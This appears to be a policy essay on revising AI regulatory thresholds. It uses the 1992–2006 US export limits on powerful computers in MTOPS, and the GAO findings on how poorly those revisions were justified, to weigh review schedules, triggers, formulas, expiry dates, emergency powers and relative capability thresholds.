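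Posner and Gersen (2007) argue in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that restrictions on when lawmakers can act help keep them faithful to the public, because the timing of a law affects who gains and who loses. For example, if no change to a threshold could take effect for six months, a company would gain less from lobbying for a change to help a model due out next month.

### Export limits on computers, 1992–2006

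US limits on exporting powerful computers are a close precedent for AI compute thresholds, and officials revised them often. Fast computers help people design nuclear weapons and break codes, so exporters needed a licence to sell machines above a certain speed to countries such as China, India and Russia. Until 2006 the government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second.

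The dates and limits in the table come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. For 1996 to 2000, the table shows the limits for civilian buyers; the limits for military buyers were lower.

| Announced | Limit | Increase | Time since the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | – | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7-fold | About 2 years |
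| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7-fold | About 2 years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8-fold | 3½ years |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6-fold | About 6 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold | 7 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3-fold | Under 5 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold | 1 year |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New unit | 4 years |

In 1997 Congress required the president to justify each new limit in a report, then wait six months before the limit could take effect. The wait turned out to be too long for the technology. The first increase under this law took effect on 1 February 2000, the same day the Clinton administration announced the second. The second took effect on 14 August, and the administration notified Congress of a third on 30 August. In October Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

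Under the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, the president's report had to cover three subjects: whether other countries already sold computers between the old and new limits, what military uses such computers could have, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO had to assess the changes and repeatedly found similar faults. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the government had decided on the 1996 increase before identifying how countries such as India and Pakistan could use the machines for military purposes. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that year's increase inadequately justified. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's last report in the series, on the 2006 limit, also did not fully address the three subjects.

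The jump to 190,000 MTOPS shows how this happened. An industry group had written to ask for a higher limit, and the president's report repeated an industry prediction that servers near that speed would be widely available by early 2002. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO checked with the ten manufacturers named in the president's report and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Commerce officials said they hadn't studied foreign supply because companies had made their case informally, and senior officials added that the department lacked the resources.

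Waiting for better evidence would probably have done exporters little harm. In 2001 the department received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved all but one.

Officials were also revising a threshold measured in MTOPS, a unit that experts had stopped trusting. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments had called it a poor basis for export controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) added that a buyer could link many slower computers, none of which needed a licence. But the law specified MTOPS. The commerce secretary said in 2002 that replacing it would require a change in the law, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions. The government raised the threshold six times after the 1995 study before it finally replaced the unit without amending the statute.

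### How the new unit worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, explained the switch in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula counted simple operations that cheap processors performed in bulk for sound and video, which could overstate a machine's performance on scientific work by a factor of two. It also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector computers, specialised machines that mattered more for national security.

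The new formula counted only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplied the total by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others. A limit of 0.75 therefore allowed about 0.83 trillion operations a second on vector machines (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and 2.5 trillion on other machines (0.75 ÷ 0.3). A regulator could similarly weight different kinds of AI compute, such as pre-training and reinforcement learning, if researchers could show how much each adds to a dangerous ability, which they can't yet do reliably.

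The Bureau of Industry and Security switched units with little disruption to exporters. Every computer at or below the old limit was also below the new one, so no exporter needed a licence because of the change. For several other, smaller limits, officials found a chip that had scored at the old limit, calculated its score in the new unit and rounded up. An AI regulator moving from a compute threshold to a test of ability could do something similar by running the test on models near the old threshold.

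While making these changes, officials found an exemption for computers up to 500 MTOPS that they had repeatedly forgotten to update. It had been useless since 1998, when the threshold for national security controls rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS. AI laws also contain several numbers, such as compute totals and revenue thresholds, so a review of one should check the rest.

This history is good evidence that officials can revise a technical limit several times in two years, though they may not justify each revision well. It is weaker evidence of how companies would cope with frequent tightening, because the main limit only rose.

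### Calendars and triggers

The simplest device is a fixed review date, but on its own it often fails. McCray and colleagues examined 32 American initiatives for revising existing rules and found that only five both committed officials to a fresh review and gathered new evidence for it, a combination they call planned adaptation. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone had kept any of them.

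A review schedule needs funding and someone who can enforce it, as environmental groups have done with the five-year air-quality reviews. Expert panels used to revise America's recommended nutrient intakes about every five years, but after their core funding ended in 1995, they had to find sponsors for each review. A legislature that orders a yearly review of an AI threshold should therefore also fund the testing.

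A credible review date also encourages research because, as McCray and colleagues point out, researchers have little reason to study a question that officials have closed for good. If evaluators knew that a regulator would reconsider its hacking test every June, they could have evidence ready in May.

Fixed review dates don't help much when AI advances suddenly, so a law can also require a review after a particular event. American aviation works this way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil air accident and recommends changes, and the regulator decides whether to make them. Transport authorities have adopted over 80% of the board's recommendations. Congress made the board independent of the transport department in 1975, after cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft and critics accused officials of resisting the board's advice.

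Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to combine periodic reviews with extra ones after new releases and serious incidents. A regulator could use the same triggers to review its thresholds. But if officials decide for themselves whether a trigger has occurred, they can avoid a review by deciding that it hasn't. It is safer to use a trigger that outsiders can observe, such as the first time a model completes a certain public test. Near misses should also trigger a review, because waiting for a disaster would be too late to protect its victims.

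### Formulas and expiry dates

A law can also contain a formula that changes the threshold automatically. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have raised its training-cost threshold with inflation, and a legislature could lower a compute threshold by a fixed factor every year. This makes revisions predictable, because a developer could work out the 2029 threshold in 2027. The formula also leaves nothing to lobby for between reviews.

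The weakness of a formula is that somebody has to choose the rate. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP, and a law sets the threshold there and divides it by three every year. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, then after two years the ability would take 10^24 FLOP and the threshold would be 1.1 × 10^25, about 11 times too high. Leaving the threshold at 10^26 would be much worse, since it would then be 100 times too high. If the compute needed only halved each year, the ability would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, and the formula would have lowered the threshold too far. A regulator should therefore check the formula periodically, and it cannot rely on any formula to detect when compute has stopped being a useful proxy.

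An expiry date is meant to force a decision, because the threshold disappears unless somebody renews it. The Export Administration Act, the law behind the computer limits, expired on 20 August 2001, but President George W. Bush had ordered three days earlier that its regulations would continue under emergency powers. Congress didn't repeal and replace the expired law until August 2018, so for 17 years the expiry date mostly led to renewals of a state of emergency.

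The outcome would have been worse if the limits had lapsed with no replacement. An AI threshold with an expiry date needs a fallback, such as the old number or a formula. Expiry dates seem better suited to exemptions, since companies that want to keep an exemption then have to justify it again.

### Emergency changes and one-way rules

US workplace safety law lets the labour secretary issue an emergency standard when workers face grave danger from a toxic substance or new hazard. The standard takes effect as soon as it is published, and the secretary then has six months to issue a permanent one through the normal procedure. A similar power would be useful when an AI threshold turns out to miss a dangerous model.

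Regulators may be tempted to overuse emergency powers, and courts may block their use. In 1977, the workplace regulator OSHA tried to impose an emergency limit on benzene, but an appeals court suspended it before it took effect. An AI law could reduce both problems by making an emergency threshold lapse after six months unless the regulator confirmed it. Developers would then know how long an unjustified restriction could last.

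Another way to favour caution is to make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. The computer export law did this with its list of restricted countries. The president could add a country without waiting, but had to report to Congress and wait 120 days to remove one. In 2006 the new limit took effect on 24 April, but Bulgaria's removal from the list did not take effect until 3 June.

Making a threshold harder to loosen than to tighten makes sense where a missed danger can't be undone, such as the release of a dangerous model's weights. The FRONTIER Act would do the reverse by letting an official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. A reasonable objection to making loosening hard is that a regulator may hesitate to tighten a threshold on early evidence if it can't easily correct a mistake. An emergency threshold that expires automatically avoids this problem because removing it doesn't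 require the slow procedure. For a threshold that only triggers paperwork, it is probably fairer to use the same procedure for tightening and loosening.

### Protecting developers who relied on the old threshold

Advance notice gives developers time to adjust, but the right amount depends on the duty. The FRONTIER Act's 180 days would be a sensible period for writing a safety framework but much too long for adding safeguards to a model that can already help with a serious attack. A regulator could require a newly covered developer to test its model within a month and complete the documents within six.

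It is harder to decide how new rules should apply to models already on sale. The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Some relief is fair, because a developer may not have kept the training records that a later law requires. But an old model is as dangerous as a new one with the same abilities, and a generous exemption encourages developers to rush out models before the deadline. It would be better to excuse existing models from duties about training, but still require tests and any necessary safeguards. The relief should end when a developer substantially changes the model.

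Published reasons help developers predict the next change and give critics something to dispute. The computer limits show that a duty to publish reasons isn't enough. GAO explained in detail what was wrong with the case for 190,000 MTOPS, but by then the new limit had been in force for five months. A stronger rule would bar the regulator from loosening a threshold until an independent body confirmed that the regulator had addressed every subject the law lists. The body wouldn't need to agree with the regulator's conclusion, and a short deadline would keep the delay small.

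### Absolute and relative lines

The methods above all revise a number from time to time, but a relative threshold moves without revision because it compares each model with the best ones. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities also refers to the most advanced models, although its compute threshold is an absolute number.

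If a law covers every model that scores at least as well as the best model of a year earlier, a developer's duties depend on how quickly its rivals improve. Suppose the best score was 50 in January 2027 and 60 in January 2028. In January 2028 the threshold is 50, so the law covers a model that scores 55. In January 2029 the threshold rises to 60 and the law no longer covers that model, though its capabilities haven't changed. If the best score in January 2028 had been only 55, the law would still cover the model a year later.

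Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their definition would cover very few systems if progress slowed and many if progress were rapid. A specialised model with one dangerous ability could also fall outside the definition because it does badly on general tests.

The usual defence of releasing older models is that restricting them achieves little once better ones are available. The US State Department made a similar argument in 2002, saying that the government could no longer control fast computers effectively because buyers could link ordinary ones together. Defense officials told GAO that the government chose the export limit of 190,000 MTOPS based on the market and what it thought it could control, not on what people could do with the machines. Computers at or below that speed could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own military needs.

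The State Department had a point, since a limit that buyers can easily get around burdens exporters for little benefit. But the Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that linked computers did not match a single powerful machine. Before loosening a limit, a regulator should check whether buyers can get comparable computing power elsewhere, and in this case officials mostly took the industry's word for it.

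Relative thresholds are a sensible trigger for incident reports and broad evaluations, because new and unexpected abilities will often appear first in the most advanced models. Absolute thresholds are better for safeguards against a known danger, such as help with biological weapons, because that danger doesn't shrink when rival models improve. A law could use both and cover any model that crosses either.

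The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the government's AI testing centre develop a definition that tracks the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and covers a relatively small number of models. Basing the definition on capabilities is a good idea, but those two aims may conflict. If 200 models can help somebody build a weapon, a definition that covers only the 20 most capable leaves out 180 dangerous ones.

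Thresholds set relative to rivals' scores are also harder to plan around, because a developer can't know before training how well its rivals will score. Brundage and colleagues note that imperfect proxies such as compute are more predictable for companies. A regulator could make a relative threshold less uncertain by calculating it each January and publishing it as a fixed score for the year.

### One finding in March, several possible dates

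Suppose a law sets a cut-off of 50% on a hacking test. On 1 March 2027, an evaluation shows that models scoring 40% can already carry out the attack the law was meant to prevent, so the cut-off is too high. How soon could a lower cut-off bind developers?

The answer depends partly on how long officials take to check the finding and draft the change. The table includes one month for this, or two weeks in an emergency. For an ordinary agency rule, it also includes a month for public comments and another to answer them. These periods are invented, but the other delays come from real laws or procedures.

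| Route | Main steps | Earliest date | Where the delay comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| State statute | Legislature passes a bill by autumn | 1 January 2028 | California's timetable for SB 53 |
| EU delegated act | Commission adopts it on 1 April; Parliament and Council don't object | 1 July 2027, or 1 October if either extends the period | Article 97 of the AI Act: three months, plus three |
| US agency rule | Proposal on 1 April, final rule on 1 June | 1 July 2027 | Administrative Procedure Act: normally 30 days after publication |
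| Agency rule with the FRONTIER Act's notice period | Same | 28 November 2027 | The bill: at least 180 days after publication |
| Rule under the computer export procedure | Report to Congress on 1 April | 31 May 2027 | The export law: 60 days |
| Emergency power | Publication on 15 March | 15 March 2027; permanent rule due by 15 September | Workplace safety law: immediate effect, then six months |

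Some of these dates could be earlier. California's constitution lets an urgent bill take effect immediately if two-thirds of each house approve it, and an EU delegated act can take effect sooner if Parliament and the Council both say they won't object. The FRONTIER Act row uses only the notice period that the bill would apply to changes in the compute threshold.

The export procedure is quick partly because it skips public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security used an exception for military and foreign affairs when it put the 2006 formula into effect on the day of publication, 80 days after the president's report to Congress. Agreeing on the formula took much longer. The Defense and Energy departments assessed the options in 2004, and in April 2005 the United States proposed the new limit to the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export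 controls. They agreed to it that December. An AI regulator that wanted other countries to adopt the same cut-off would probably face a similar delay.

The slower routes could also follow an emergency change. A regulator with both powers could lower the cut-off to 40% on 15 March and propose a permanent rule on 1 April. It would have time to repeat the evaluation and hear objections before finishing that rule in June. If the second evaluation showed that the first was wrong, perhaps because the test questions had leaked into the models' training data, the regulator could withdraw the emergency cut-off and restore the old one. If a statute had lowered the cut-off, developers might have to wait for legislators to vote again.
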